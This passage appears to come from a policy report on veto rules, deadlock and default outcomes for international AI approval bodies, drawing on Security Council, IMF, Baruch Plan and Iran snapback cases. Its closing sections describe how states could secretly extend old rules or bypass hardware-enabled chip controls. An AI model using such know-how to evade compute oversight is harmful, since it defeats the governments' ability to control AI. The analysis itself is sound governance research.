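Tsebelis offers a way to tell whether a new veto will matter. He defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. He calls the set of options that every veto player prefers to the status quo its "winset", and only options in that set can replace the status quo.

Suppose an AI agreement allows 20 inspections a year, and two states can each veto any change. One wants 60 inspections and the other wants 40, and each will accept any number closer to its ideal than 20 is. The first will therefore accept any increase up to 100 and the second any increase up to 60, so they can agree on any increase up to 60. If a third state that wants 50 joins with a veto, that range stays the same. Tsebelis says that the existing players "absorb" such a member. A third state that wants 25 would instead cut the range to between 20 and 30,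 and one that wants 10 would block any change.

The outcome also depends on who makes the proposal. If the state that wants 60 can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer to the state that wants 40, it can get almost 60. If their roles reverse, the result is 40. In most AI schemes the developer proposes the run or the release, so it can ask for the riskiest version that it expects the approvers to accept. Letting approvers attach conditions, instead of only answering yes or no, would reduce that advantage.

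The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock give a reason to hesitate before requiring another member's approval, even if that member's views would change nothing. *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their book *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), describes two costs of a voting rule for each member of a group. External costs are the harm a member expects from other people's decisions. These fall as more people have to agree, and reach zero at unanimity because each member can block a decision that would harm them. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, and they rise steeply as the rule approaches unanimity. The best rule has the lowest total of the two.

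Another chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, explains the steep rise. When any four out of five approvals will do, the others can replace a member who asks too much. When all five are necessary, each member holds a monopoly on something the others need and can try to claim the whole benefit of the agreement. Buchanan and Tullock's example is a zoning rule that lets 20% of nearby property owners block a change in land use. A stubborn owner who hopes for a large payment has to worry that too few neighbours will join the protest, so getting the consent of 80% is much easier than getting everyone's.

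Requiring unanimity reduces external cost to zero only for members, and only for harm from the group's decisions. A release that every approver supports can still harm people outside the group, and a system that the group failed to restrict can harm members too.

A sixth approver with a veto can shrink the range of possible agreements if its views lie outside the existing range, and it can hold out for concessions wherever its views lie. It can also block safe releases by honest mistake. In the worked example, going from five out of five to six out of six lowers the share of safe releases that pass from 59% to 53%. The same member is much less of an obstacle without a veto. Requiring five approvals out of six would pass 89% of safe releases and 0.16% of unsafe ones, which for most purposes looks better than requiring unanimity among either five or six.

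Bostrom and colleagues also question whether a country should get a vote if it intends to go ahead whatever the result, since it would gain influence over the others and give up nothing in return. This is a reason to give votes only to countries that agree to accept the outcome, though the most powerful states may refuse.

The economists Buchanan and Tullock conclude that deeply divided groups should decide fewer things together. Members of such groups fear one another's decisions, so they insist on near unanimity, but bargaining is also hardest for them. For the United States and China, this suggests requiring joint approval for a short list of very dangerous actions rather than for every modest training run.

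They also recommend different rules for different decisions, with near-unanimity for those that could severely harm a member. Votes could also carry different weights. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) treats whether to build an AI system for a given use as a collective decision. It suggests that different groups' preferences may deserve different weights at different stages of development, but proposes no thresholds.

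### Majorities, weighted votes and the IMF

Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) estimates that about 45% of international organisations after the Second World War used majority voting, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted votes. The survey is rough and relied partly on conversations with language models. Security organisations are more likely than others to use unanimity. States readily join organisations that require unanimity because nobody can outvote them, but these organisations then have trouble deciding anything. Simple majority voting is quick, but states that expect to be outvoted may not join.

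Weighted votes are mainly a way to get powerful states to join. The International Seabed Authority, which oversees deep-sea mining, had no weighted voting and failed to get the United States to join. Under Intelsat's interim rules, which did weight votes, important decisions required the American votes plus another 12.5%, so the United States had to win over at least some Europeans. After 60 days the extra requirement dropped to 8.5%, which the United States could get without European support. The Europeans could therefore delay a decision and bargain over it, but they could not block it forever.

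A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its power. Petróczy (2025), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, notes that Luxembourg once had votes in the Council of the European Union that could never affect a result. Under simple majority voting in Forethought's AI plan, the same would be true of every member's votes except those of the United States.

A the approval threshold can give one member a veto without naming it in the rules, as happens at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble. Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* explains that a simple majority can approve loans and many other matters, while major decisions need 70% or 85% of the votes. The United States holds 16.49%, by Petróczy's figures. The other members together hold 83.51%, so they cannot reach 85% without it.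 No other country can block a decision alone, but Japan, China and Germany could do so together with 17.5%.

A country loses this kind of veto when its share of the votes drops to 15% or less, whereas the vetoes in the UN Charter don't expire. But the United States can protect its veto because, as Forethought notes, changes to quotas, which determine most of the votes, also need 85%. An AI agreement could avoid this by automatically recalculating shares from an agreed measure, such as computing capacity, though members would then have a reason to build more capacity.

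Petróczy measures power with the Banzhaf index, which counts the winning coalitions that would lose if a given member left, as a share of the total for all members. At a 50% threshold, the United States has 23% of the power with 16.49% of the votes. At 85%, its index falls to 2.91%, the same as Japan's and China's, even though only the United States has a veto. The index treats all coalitions as equally likely, and the few that reach 85% mostly do so narrowly, so losing any large member would defeat them. The index doesn't show that the United States can block a decision alone while Japan needs partners, which is the difference that matters most to a negotiator.

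Members' voting power would match their share of the votes most closely at a threshold of 58% or 60%, according to Petróczy. But even these modest thresholds make decisions much harder to pass. About half of all possible coalitions can win at 50%, compared with 26% at 58% and 20% at 60%.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to put the technology under shared control. The plan failed partly over whether a country that broke the rules could veto its own punishment.

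A March report had laid the groundwork. It came from a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and a panel of advisers under David Lilienthal, and it proposed that an international authority control the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for bombs. No country would be allowed to do this work itself, so the discovery of a national plant would warn everyone. The report included little about punishment. Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the American proposal, considered that a fatal gap. On 14 June he told the new UN Atomic Energy Commission that violators must face certain punishment and that no permanent member could use its veto to protect them. Once the system of control was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

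Acheson thought Baruch's addition would achieve nothing, because under any voting rule, if a great power started building bombs in defiance of the treaty, the others would have to choose between confronting it and giving way.

Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out the controls, and the veto would stay. The Soviet Union had substantial reasons for this. Under Baruch's plan, foreign inspectors would survey its mines and factories while the Americans still had their bombs. The United States could count on a friendly majority in the authority that would control part of the Soviet economy and influence how long the transition lasted. The veto was Moscow's main protection against such majorities throughout the United Nations. The plan would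 also have stopped the Soviet bomb project before it succeeded, while American scientists would still have known how to build a bomb.

The commission endorsed the main American proposals on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote made no difference because the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution approving the commission's reports in June 1948 and tested its first bomb in August 1949.

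Giving way on the veto would probably not have saved the plan, because the dispute over who had to act first was more fundamental. That dispute could easily recur with AI. A state whose companies are six months behind would have the same reason to object to admitting inspectors before the leader gives anything up. The leader's promise would also be harder to verify. The United States could have dismantled its bombs in front of witnesses, but a developer cannot easily prove that it has deleted every copy of a model.

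The veto was more open to compromise than Baruch's speech suggested. Late in 1946 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, accepted that it would not apply to the inspectors' daily work, but insisted on keeping it for punishment. An AI agreement could start from that division. If Acheson was right, letting a great power keep its veto over punishment does the others little harm. A veto over inspections is much more harmful because it can keep the others from discovering violations.

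## Recognising deadlock: the Security Council's record

The Soviet Union and the other four permanent members kept the veto that Baruch wanted to limit. Their vetoes since then are easy to count, but deadlocks are harder to identify, because the Council may pass a better text soon after a veto or stay stuck for months without one.

### Eighty years of vetoes

The 320 vetoes up to the end of 2025 blocked 264 draft resolutions and amendments, by Security Council Report's count. The number of drafts is lower because two or three members sometimes veto the same one. Vetoes blocked at least three more drafts in 2026. In April, China and Russia vetoed one on shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. In September, they vetoed another that would have kept a panel of experts monitoring sanctions on Iran (Anadolu Agency, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*,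 2026). Russia alone vetoed an American draft on Western Sahara on 30 October.

| Period | Drafts vetoed | Drafts vetoed per year | Vetoes cast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946–1989 | 193 | 4.4 | 233 |
| 1990–2014 | 30 | 1.2 | 36 |
| 2015–2024 | 37 | 3.7 | 47 |
| 2025 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2026, to early December | at least 3 | – | at least 5 |
| Total | at least 267 | | at least 325 |

The Soviet Union and Russia account for 158 of these vetoes, the United States for 94, the United Kingdom for 30, China for 23 and France for 18. The remaining two came in private votes on the choice of a Secretary-General, and the official records don't show who cast them. *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026) leaves them out for that reason, so published totals can differ by two.

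Until 1965 the Soviet Union vetoed often and the United States never did, because the UN's membership leaned towards the West. Fifty-one Soviet vetoes blocked applications for UN membership. The United States cast its first veto in 1970 and has vetoed more than any other member since then, most often to protect Israel. France and the United Kingdom last used their vetoes in December 1989, when they joined the United States in blocking a condemnation of its invasion of Panama.

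Permanent members vetoed only ten draft resolutions in the 1990s, the fewest of any decade. Security Council Report attributes this to unusually good relations among the permanent members and to American dominance, which many governments accepted and others were too weak to challenge. A low veto count can therefore reflect one member's strength as well as real agreement. If one state were far ahead in AI, the other approvers might rarely refuse approval because they could not risk offending it.

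Those quiet years also included some of the Council's worst failures. The threat of a veto helped prevent meaningful action on Rwanda. NATO went to war over Kosovo in 1999 without the Council's authorisation because NATO members expected Russia to veto it. That veto was never cast, so it does not appear in any count of vetoes.

Vetoes have become much more frequent since 2015. Syria's civil war accounts for 14 of the 37 drafts blocked in the following decade, but even without Syria the rate more than doubled, from about one draft a year between 1990 and 2014 to 2.3 a year. Vetoes blocked seven drafts in 2024, the most since 1986, including drafts on Gaza, Sudan and North Korea.

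Syria is the clearest case of prolonged deadlock. Russia has vetoed 18 drafts on the country since 2011, and China joined it on ten of them. By August 2015 the war had killed more than 250,000 people. Bad drafting might explain one veto, but it is unlikely to explain 18 by the same member on one subject. The members still agreed on some things, including, for several years, the delivery of aid across Syria's borders. An AI approval body should count refusals by approver and by subject, since a modest overall rate could hide one state that refuses everything from a rival's laboratory.

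### Few vetoes and few decisions

The Council adopted fewer resolutions even as vetoes became rarer, so a count of vetoes alone would have suggested that it was recovering. The United Nations reported that vetoes in 2025 were at their lowest since 2021, and members vetoed only one draft in the first half of 2026. The Council adopted 44 resolutions in 2025, the fewest since 1991, and 14 in the first half of 2026, two fewer than in the same months of 2025.

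Council members have also agreed less on the resolutions that did pass. According to Security Council Report's *The Security Council in 2026* (2026), all 15 members supported 84% of resolutions from 2014 to 2023, 65% in 2024, 61% in 2025 and 57% in the first half of 2026. The drop from 61% to 57% means little, because one more unanimous vote among the 14 resolutions in that half-year would have brought the figure to 64%. The fall from 84% is too large to explain that way. A resolution passed by a divided vote is still a decision, so these figures measure disagreement more than deadlock.

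Presidential statements, which need every member's agreement, are a more sensitive sign of deadlock. The Council adopted an average of 22 a year from 2011 to 2020, but only eight in 2025 and two in the first half of 2026. In those six months, members also abandoned attempts to agree on statements about five other subjects, some after weeks of negotiation.

The Council held 18 fewer formal meetings in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, partly because it had much less to discuss on Gaza after endorsing a ceasefire plan and because some of its missions had closed. But nobody brought a draft on Ukraine, Myanmar, Sudan or the occupied Palestinian territory to a vote in those months. According to Security Council Report, such drafts would probably have faced a high risk of a veto.

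A draft can also fail without a veto. Russia vetoed an American draft on Western Sahara that had 11 votes, according to The Rio Times' *Russia Vetoes US Sahara Draft Backed by 11* (2026). The Council then voted on a Russian draft, which won only three votes, with one against and 11 abstentions, so the United States did not need its veto. Lederer's *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* (2026) reports that the UN's 35-year-old peacekeeping mission there then lost its mandate on 31 October. The deadlock ended the mandate at least six months earlier than either side had proposed, since the American draft would have ended the mission in April 2027 and the Russian draft would have extended it to October 2027.

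### The Strait of Hormuz drafts

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran struck back across the region and obstructed shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries a fifth of the world's oil. On 11 March the Council condemned Iran's attacks by 13 votes to none. Russia and China abstained instead of using their vetoes, so a text critical of Iran could still pass at that point.

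Bahrain, the sponsor of that resolution, then sought a stronger one. Its first draft would have authorised countries to use "all necessary means" to keep the strait open, the UN's usual wording for permission to use force. Russia, China and France objected, as Lederer and Amiri recount in *Russia and China veto watered-down UN resolution* (2026). Bahrain removed every reference to offensive action and proposed "all defensive means necessary" instead. Before the vote it weakened the text again by removing the authorisation and limiting the draft to the strait, excluding neighbouring waters.

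The final version "strongly encourages" states that use the route to coordinate defensive efforts, such as escorting merchant ships and deterring attempts to close the strait, and demands that Iran stop attacking vessels. Bahrain had worked closely on it with Jordan and the other Gulf monarchies, which wanted safe passage for shipping and saw Iran's blockade as a threat to their existence.

The Council voted on 7 April, hours before a deadline that President Trump had set for Iran to reopen the Strait of Hormuz or face attacks on its power plants and bridges. Eleven members voted in favour, Russia and China voted against, and Colombia and Pakistan abstained. The draft failed because Russia and China have veto power. Bahrain held the Council's presidency that month, so its foreign minister had to announce the result, as Brunnstrom reported in *China and Russia veto U.N. resolution on protecting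 Hormuz shipping* (2026).

China and Russia argued that governments could read the text as approving the use of force without clear limits, including when escorting ships. They also objected that the text ignored what they considered the cause of the crisis, the American and Israeli attacks on Iran.

Their argument about force was much stronger against the first draft than against the last, which authorised nothing. It still had some substance, because the United States might have cited the clause on deterrence while threatening to bomb Iran that same night. Softening the shipping clauses could not meet their other complaint, which was about the cause of the war. Bahrain had made its concessions on force, and there may never have been a text that both the Gulf states and Russia would accept. Lederer and Amiri doubt that adopting the draft would have affected the war, because Bahrain had weakened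 it so much in its failed attempt to avoid a veto.

France opposed the authorisation of force and voted for the draft after Bahrain removed that provision. The tables show no French veto since 1989, but France's power to cast one presumably helped to change the text.

The next Hormuz draft does not appear in the tables. Bahrain and the United States wrote it to address clearing mines from the strait. By early May it was final and apparently had 138 co-sponsors, more than 70% of the UN's members. China and Russia expressed concerns about its provisions, a veto looked likely, and the draft never came to a vote. Diplomats call it a pocket veto when an expected veto keeps a proposal from being put to a vote. A plainer name is a threatened veto. It stops a proposal as effectively as a real veto, and the objector avoids the General Assembly debate that normally follows one.

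Threatened vetoes are hard to count because sponsors usually circulate a draft as an official document only when they expect it to pass. Security Council Report suggests that a think tank or university could keep a record by regularly questioning Council members. Open threats would be fairly easy to collect that way, but it would be harder to identify any ideas that sponsors dropped after guessing how Russia or the United States would react.

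An AI approval body might see even less, because a developer that expected a refusal could decide not to apply, and commercial secrecy would hide that it had considered applying. Some of these missing applications would show that the scheme was working, since it is supposed to discourage dangerous releases. The body could identify these more easily if developers had to register proposals early and give a reason for withdrawing them.

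### How one dispute left every committee without a chair

The Council does much of its routine work through committees and working groups. Sanctions committees, for example, consider requests for exemptions and review reports from experts who monitor compliance. Elected members usually chair these bodies. The elected and incoming members draw up a list of chairs, which the permanent members must then approve. By custom, no appointment is final until the members have agreed on all of them.

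Security Council Report's *A Second Year of Delays in the Allocation of Subsidiary Body Chairs* (2026) describes how this custom delayed the appointments for 2026. The United States first objected to Colombia as chair of the Haiti committee, apparently because the two countries' presidents were quarrelling. Colombia gave up its claim in December 2025, and several members thought a deal was close.

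The committee on Iran then became the obstacle. China and Russia reject the return of UN sanctions on Iran and don't recognise the committee that oversees them, so they refused any list that included it. France, the United Kingdom and the United States insisted on including it. Because the chairs were to be approved as a package, the dispute also left the committees on Libya, Yemen and South Sudan without chairs, although it wasn't about them.

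Colombia tried to separate the two matters. Under its plan, the members would agree informally on a chair for the Iran committee, the committee would meet to appoint that person, and the Council would then publish a list of all the other chairs. The three Western powers had strongly opposed splitting the package, but they seem to have accepted this plan. China and Russia were reluctant because it required the Iran committee, which they don't recognise, to meet.

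In the meantime, each month's Council president has handled the committees' urgent work and little else, partly because of the workload and partly because some members apparently think there would be less pressure for a deal if the committees worked normally. The working group on children and armed conflict aims to adopt 14 sets of conclusions every two years, but it adopted one in 2025 and has a backlog of seven reports from that year.

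The members are supposed to agree on chairs provisionally by 1 October of the previous year. They have never met that target, but they used to miss it by much less. They settled the posts for 2022 in early January, those for 2024 in late January and those for 2025 on 29 May. For 2026 they still had no agreement on 19 August, when the elected and incoming members complained publicly of the longest delay in the Council's history. In *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*, Massoud (2026) quotes Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, who thinks Russia, with China's implicit support, was retaliating for the return of the Iran sanctions. Russia's ambassador instead accused Western members of refusing to reconsider outdated sanctions on several other countries.

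If Forti is right, the chairs for Libya and Yemen were useful to Russia mainly because other members wanted them filled. This is the hold-out problem that Buchanan and Tullock described, and the package makes it worse because a member that objects to one post can hold up all of them. Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) suggests announcing the posts that members have agreed on while they negotiate over the rest. That would make it harder for a member to accept a disappointment over one post in return for another. The drawback would probably be worth accepting for an AI body whose inspectors have to be in place before anyone can train a model safely.

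The selection of the next UN Secretary-General is also running late. The Council recommended Ban Ki-moon on 9 October 2006 and António Guterres on 6 October 2016. By 19 November 2026, eight secret ballots had produced no successor to Guterres, and officials were considering an acting chief or an extension of his term, according to *UN could soon be leaderless as race to succeed Guterres stalls* (The Straits Times, 2026). *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the Council still had not chosen a candidate to recommend in early December. Guterres's term ends on 31 December. He blamed divisions among the great powers and called the Council "paralysed", according to *‘Paralysed’ Security Council stalls UN chief election* (Global Issues, 2026). These ballots are informal polls, so they don't add to the veto count either.

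### When a block does some good

Russia has told the General Assembly that the veto should push members to compromise, and that many vetoes result from sponsors' tactical attempts to make an opponent look bad. The argument is self-serving but has some force. A sponsor can call a vote it knows it will lose to embarrass the member that blocks it, so a count of vetoes can exaggerate deadlock as well as understate it. Compromise also sometimes follows a veto. In July 2022 Russia vetoed a draft on aid deliveries to Syria, and the Council later agreed to continue them. Over Hormuz, the prospect of a veto removed an open-ended permission to use force in the middle of a war, which may well have been good.

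Nearly everyone who blocks something claims to be preventing harm, so it helps to see who else objects. France's opposition made the case against Bahrain's first draft more credible, because France was not defending Iran and later supported the final draft. Only China and Russia opposed that final draft.

An approver that wants a safer release should also be able to name a test or restriction that would satisfy it, and then accept the release once the developer has met that condition. If it instead raises a new objection whenever the developer meets the old one, it probably has another aim.

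An objector with a direct stake in the outcome deserves less trust. The Yalta rule on abstention reflects this, but it has fallen out of use. By one scholar's count, members followed it eight times between 1946 and 1951, then ignored it 16 times between 1952 and 1990. More recently, Russia has vetoed draft resolutions on its own war in Ukraine.

The best evidence would be what happens after a block, and an AI body has an advantage over the Council in gathering it. Nobody can rerun April 2026 with the Hormuz resolution in force, but testers can keep examining a model after the approvers refuse to release it. If they find the danger the objector predicted, the refusal was useful. If they run every test the objector asked for and find nothing, but the objector still won't consent, the refusal looks much more like obstruction. A clean result is weaker evidence than a discovered danger, though,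 because tests can miss things.

### What an approval body could monitor

An AI approval body could watch for the signs of deadlock found in the Council's record. Each sign can have a harmless explanation, so the body would need to record the reasons as well as the numbers.

| Sign | What to record | Harmless explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals withdrawn | Every registered proposal that never reaches a vote, and the sponsor's reason | The developer found a fault and is fixing it |
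| Longer time to decision | Days since the complete application, including cases still open | The cases are harder or need more tests |
| Texts weakened | Each draft, and which approver asked for each change | The change corrected a real mistake |
| Unrelated matters linked | Conditions that have nothing to do with the proposal, and decisions that can only pass together | The parties made a trade that suits all of them |
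| Posts left vacant | How long each post has been empty, and which of its duties nobody is doing | Qualified candidates are scarce |

The effect of weakening a text depends on what the text does. Approvers who add conditions to a release weaken the permission and probably make people safer. But if they weaken a safety standard until everyone supports it, the standard may end up restricting nothing.

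If the body calculates its average delay only from completed decisions, it leaves out the cases that are stuck, and the average can improve while the deadlock gets worse. It should therefore also publish the age of its oldest undecided case.

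## Deciding what happens when no decision is reached

Publishing the age of the oldest undecided case pressures the approvers, but it does not settle the case. A scheme also needs a default rule for what happens automatically when the approvers reach no decision. The default can matter more than the number of votes required.

In the earlier example, three states with vetoes want 60, 40 and 10 inspections a year. If the default is the current 20 inspections, the number stays at 20 because the states cannot agree on any change. If the treaty instead sets the number at 60 whenever they fail to agree, the state that wants 60 can veto any change. This triples the number of inspections without changing the states or their vetoes.

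| Default | Example | Who gains from a deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| The action stays forbidden | A training run that needs an American and a Chinese signature, in the draft by Scher and colleagues | Anyone who wants to stop the run, including a commercial rival |
| The action goes ahead after a deadline | The end of the Security Council's work on Iran's nuclear programme, due on 18 October 2025 | Whoever wants the action |
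| An existing permission lapses | UN aid deliveries into north-west Syria | Whoever would like the activity to end |
| A restriction returns | UN sanctions on Iran | Whoever wants the restriction back |

Keeping an action forbidden is the obvious default for anything irreversible, such as publishing a model's weights, but this lets a rival block a harmless project by doing nothing.

Letting an action go ahead when the deadline passes without a decision protects a developer from an approver who never answers. But it also gives the developer a reason to send its test results late and let time run out. The approval body can limit this by starting the countdown only when the application is complete, and pausing it while it waits for the developer to answer. A body with too few testers would still permit actions that nobody had examined, so this default suits small changes to a hosted model, which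 the body can reverse later.

When a permission lapses or a restriction returns, something already under way ends, which can hurt people who rely on it. Everyone knows in advance when a permission will lapse, but a restriction returns only after someone complains.

### How the sanctions on Iran came back

In July 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in a deal with the five permanent members of the Security Council, Germany and the European Union. The Council unanimously endorsed the deal in resolution 2231 (United Nations, *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement*, 2015). This cleared the way for lifting the UN sanctions on Iran, but if Iran broke the deal, Russia or China could have vetoed any ordinary resolution to restore them.

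Resolution 2231 avoided this with a snapback, a rule that restores earlier restrictions automatically unless the approvers vote to keep them lifted. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025) sets out the procedure. A party that saw "significant non-performance" of the deal would first take its complaint to a joint commission, which had up to 35 days to resolve it. If that failed, the party could notify the Council, starting a 30-day clock. If no member proposed a resolution within ten days to continue the sanctions relief, the Council's president had to propose one and put it to a vote. The old sanctions would return unless the Council adopted such a resolution within the 30 days.

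The Council would thus vote on keeping the relief, so a veto would end it. Once a party had given notice, France, the United Kingdom or the United States could each restore the sanctions with a veto, and neither Russia nor China could prevent it. This power had a time limit, which presumably made it easier for Russia and China to accept. On 18 October 2025, known as "termination day", the Council was to stop considering Iran's nuclear programme, again without a vote.

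The United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions, and Iran then began to exceed the deal's limits. In August 2020 the United States tried to start the snapback, but most other Council members dismissed the attempt because the United States was no longer a party to the deal.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom notified the Council on 28 August 2025. They said Iran had more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over 40 times the agreed limit. Inspectors could not account for several hundred kilograms of this uranium, enriched to 60%, which is fairly close to weapons grade. The timing allowed the process to finish before Russia took over the Council's presidency in October, and before termination day. The three governments had offered to extend resolution 2231 if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its stockpile and resumed talks with the United States. Negotiations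 continued during the 30 days, so the snapback also served as a bargaining deadline, but they did not produce a deal.

South Korea held the presidency in September and put the required draft to a vote on the 19th. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to continue the relief, nine members voted against and two abstained. A week later the Council rejected, by the same count, a Chinese and Russian draft that would have delayed the snapback for six months. According to Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the “Snapback” of UN Sanctions* (2025), Western members objected that the draft required nothing of Iran in return.

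Both drafts fell so far short of nine votes that nobody had to use a veto. The default still mattered because Russia and China could have vetoed an ordinary resolution to impose sanctions, even though the nine members who voted against relief would have been just enough to pass one. Under the default, the sanctions returned overnight on 27–28 September.

### Sanctions that two permanent members don't recognise

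China, Iran and Russia had already called the notification "null and void" in a letter of 2 September. They argued that the European governments had lost the right to use the snapback by siding with the United States after its withdrawal and keeping some of their own sanctions on Iran. They also accused the Europeans of not completing the dispute procedure. This complaint has some basis, since the Europeans began it in January 2020 and then suspended it.

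Russia also relies on termination day. It told the Council in September 2026 that resolution 2231 had expired on 18 October 2025, Anadolu Agency reported. This argument works only if the snapback was invalid, because the sanctions had returned three weeks before the expiry date. Still, each side can cite an automatic provision of the same resolution, and no body that both accept can settle the dispute. UN officials treat the sanctions as restored, a position that Russia called "erroneous and unlawful" at a Council meeting in June 2026.

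Russia had tried to stop that meeting by demanding a vote on whether to hold it, but lost 11 to 2, with two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. The veto doesn't apply to votes on the agenda, so Russia and China could not block the discussion.

They had more success against the monitoring of the sanctions. The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly* explains that the snapback revived the committee that oversees the sanctions, which has no fixed term. The dispute over committee chairs has left it without a chair. The snapback also revived a panel of experts to report on violations, but the members proposed by the UN Secretary-General never won approval. The panel's mandate was due to expire on 26 September 2026. Unlike the return of the sanctions, extending the mandate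 required a vote, so a single veto was enough to end the panel. When the United States proposed another year, 11 members voted in favour and Russia and China vetoed the draft, according to Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026).

The American delegate said the experts would have exposed forbidden cooperation between Iran and its partners. By October the United States was seeking a replacement, according to *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (Massoud, 2026).

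A default can therefore overcome a veto, but the parties may still dispute whether it is valid. An AI agreement with a snapback should restore the inspectors together with the restriction, and keep both in place until the approvers vote to end them. It should also name a court or panel to rule quickly on whether a notice is valid, and specify which rules apply until it does. A great power could still ignore the ruling, but would find it harder to claim that the restriction had never returned.

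UN sanctions work only as far as governments apply them, and two of Iran's most important partners say the sanctions against it don't exist. A restriction on a hosted AI model could need only the model's operator to apply it, but a snapback comes too late once the developer has published the weights.

### What Russia gained from the Syrian aid mandate

In 2014 the Council allowed UN agencies to take aid into rebel-held parts of Syria from neighbouring countries without the Syrian government's consent. The permission would expire unless the Council kept renewing it. Russia, the government's ally, considered the arrangement a breach of Syria's sovereignty. The Council first authorised four border crossings, but by July 2020 Russia and China would agree to only one, at Bab al-Hawa on the Turkish border.

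In July 2022 thirteen Council members voted to renew the permission for a year. Russia vetoed the draft, and its own draft, for six months, won only two votes. The permission expired on 10 July. Two days later the Council accepted six months because the alternative was no permission at all. The new end date fell in January, when cutting off the aid would have done even more harm. The Council then agreed on another six months.

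In July 2023 Russia vetoed a nine-month renewal, and its own six-month draft failed again. This time no compromise followed, and the authorization lapsed. The Syrian government then offered to let the UN use the crossing for six months, on conditions the government set. The lapse had moved control of the aid from the Council to the government in Damascus, much as Russia had argued sovereignty required.

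Russia could hold out because a lapse did it little harm, while the people who needed the aid had no vote. If the aid had continued until the Council voted to stop it, Russia would have needed nine votes and no Western veto. But Russia might never have accepted an open-ended permission in 2014. Sometimes approvers will agree to a permission only if it has an end date.

End dates also make approvers reconsider arrangements that may have stopped working. The United States says it has used them this way. Security Council Report attributes the closure of the UN mission in Hodeidah, Yemen, in March 2026 largely to American concerns that the mission was no longer useful. The United States also made progress towards agreed benchmarks a condition of its support for renewing the mission in Abyei, an area that both Sudan and South Sudan claim.

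The length of an AI licence involves the same trade-off. A three-month licence lets the approvers reconsider a model four times a year in light of new tests, but it also lets any approver with a veto use each renewal to demand something unrelated.

### AI chips whose rules expire

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) examine these choices for a proposed system of controls on AI chips. A security processor sealed in with each chip would check the chip's computations against rules and block any that broke them. The rules might limit the size of training runs or require regular safety tests. Such chips would apply a default even if some governments refused to recognise it.

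In their basic design, the approvers are a few major states or groups of states, and the rules work as follows:

1. All the approvers sign each new set of rules cryptographically. The security processor holds the public keys needed to check their signatures and accepts no update without them.
2. Each update has a limited lifetime, such as three months, which the processor measures with a built-in clock.
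3. If the approvers can't agree on a new update, a smaller group, such as a majority, can extend the life of the current one.
4. If they do neither before the update expires, the chips lock. Alternatively, they fall back to a restrictive baseline that allows only certain uses.

The limited lifetime stops owners from ignoring stricter rules and gives the approvers a way to turn the chips off. An owner controls what information reaches a chip and could block any shutdown signal. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the first report in the same series, therefore concludes that the only reliable remote off-switch is a permission that expires unless someone renews it.

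*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the second report, points out that an owner whose licence lasts three months can ignore a new rule for that long. Shorter licences would bring changes into force sooner but burden operators more. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the first updates might last only a month, so the approvers can fix bugs quickly. Lifetimes could lengthen as the software matures and shorten again if AI starts to change too fast for the rules.

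The approvers could also avoid some deadlocks by requiring fewer signatures for minor changes. *Technical Options* suggests a supermajority for an update to the whole system and a smaller majority for changing a number within an agreed range. The approvers could then raise or lower a limit on training runs without renegotiating the entire agreement.

### Hostages and double signatures

If the chips lock unless every approver signs, any one approver can threaten to shut down everyone's chips to get what it wants. Aarne and Petrie consider this especially dangerous if that approver has secretly found a way to bypass the controls on its own chips, because it could then disable its rivals' chips and keep using its own.

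Allowing a smaller group to extend the old rules stops a lone approver from blocking an extension, but it can also let an approver evade stricter rules. Suppose all the approvers discover a new danger and sign stricter rules. If one signature is enough for an extension, an approver could also secretly extend the old rules and keep using them in some of its data centres. The chips there could not detect that stricter rules existed.

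Requiring more signatures for an extension makes it harder to extend the old rules in secret but easier to hold the system hostage by blocking an extension. If an extension needs *e* signatures from *n* approvers, *e* dishonest approvers can extend the old rules in secret, and *n* − *e* + 1 can block an extension and lock the chips. With five approvers and *e* = 1, one approver can secretly extend the rules, but the chips lock only if all five refuse to sign. With *e* = 3, either abuse takes three approvers. Aarne and Petrie point out that with only three approvers and a majority rule, two could hold the system hostage to extract concessions from the third.

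Aarne and Petrie propose technical remedies for secret extensions. Chips could prove remotely which version of the rules they were running, and could be designed so that they cannot return to an older one. But a government might claim that some chips had been lost in transit when they were running in a secret data centre. The approvers' signing keys could also be kept inside similar security processors, which would number every signature and never sign two conflicting versions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details of this idea to further research.

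### A baseline, or a veto over everything

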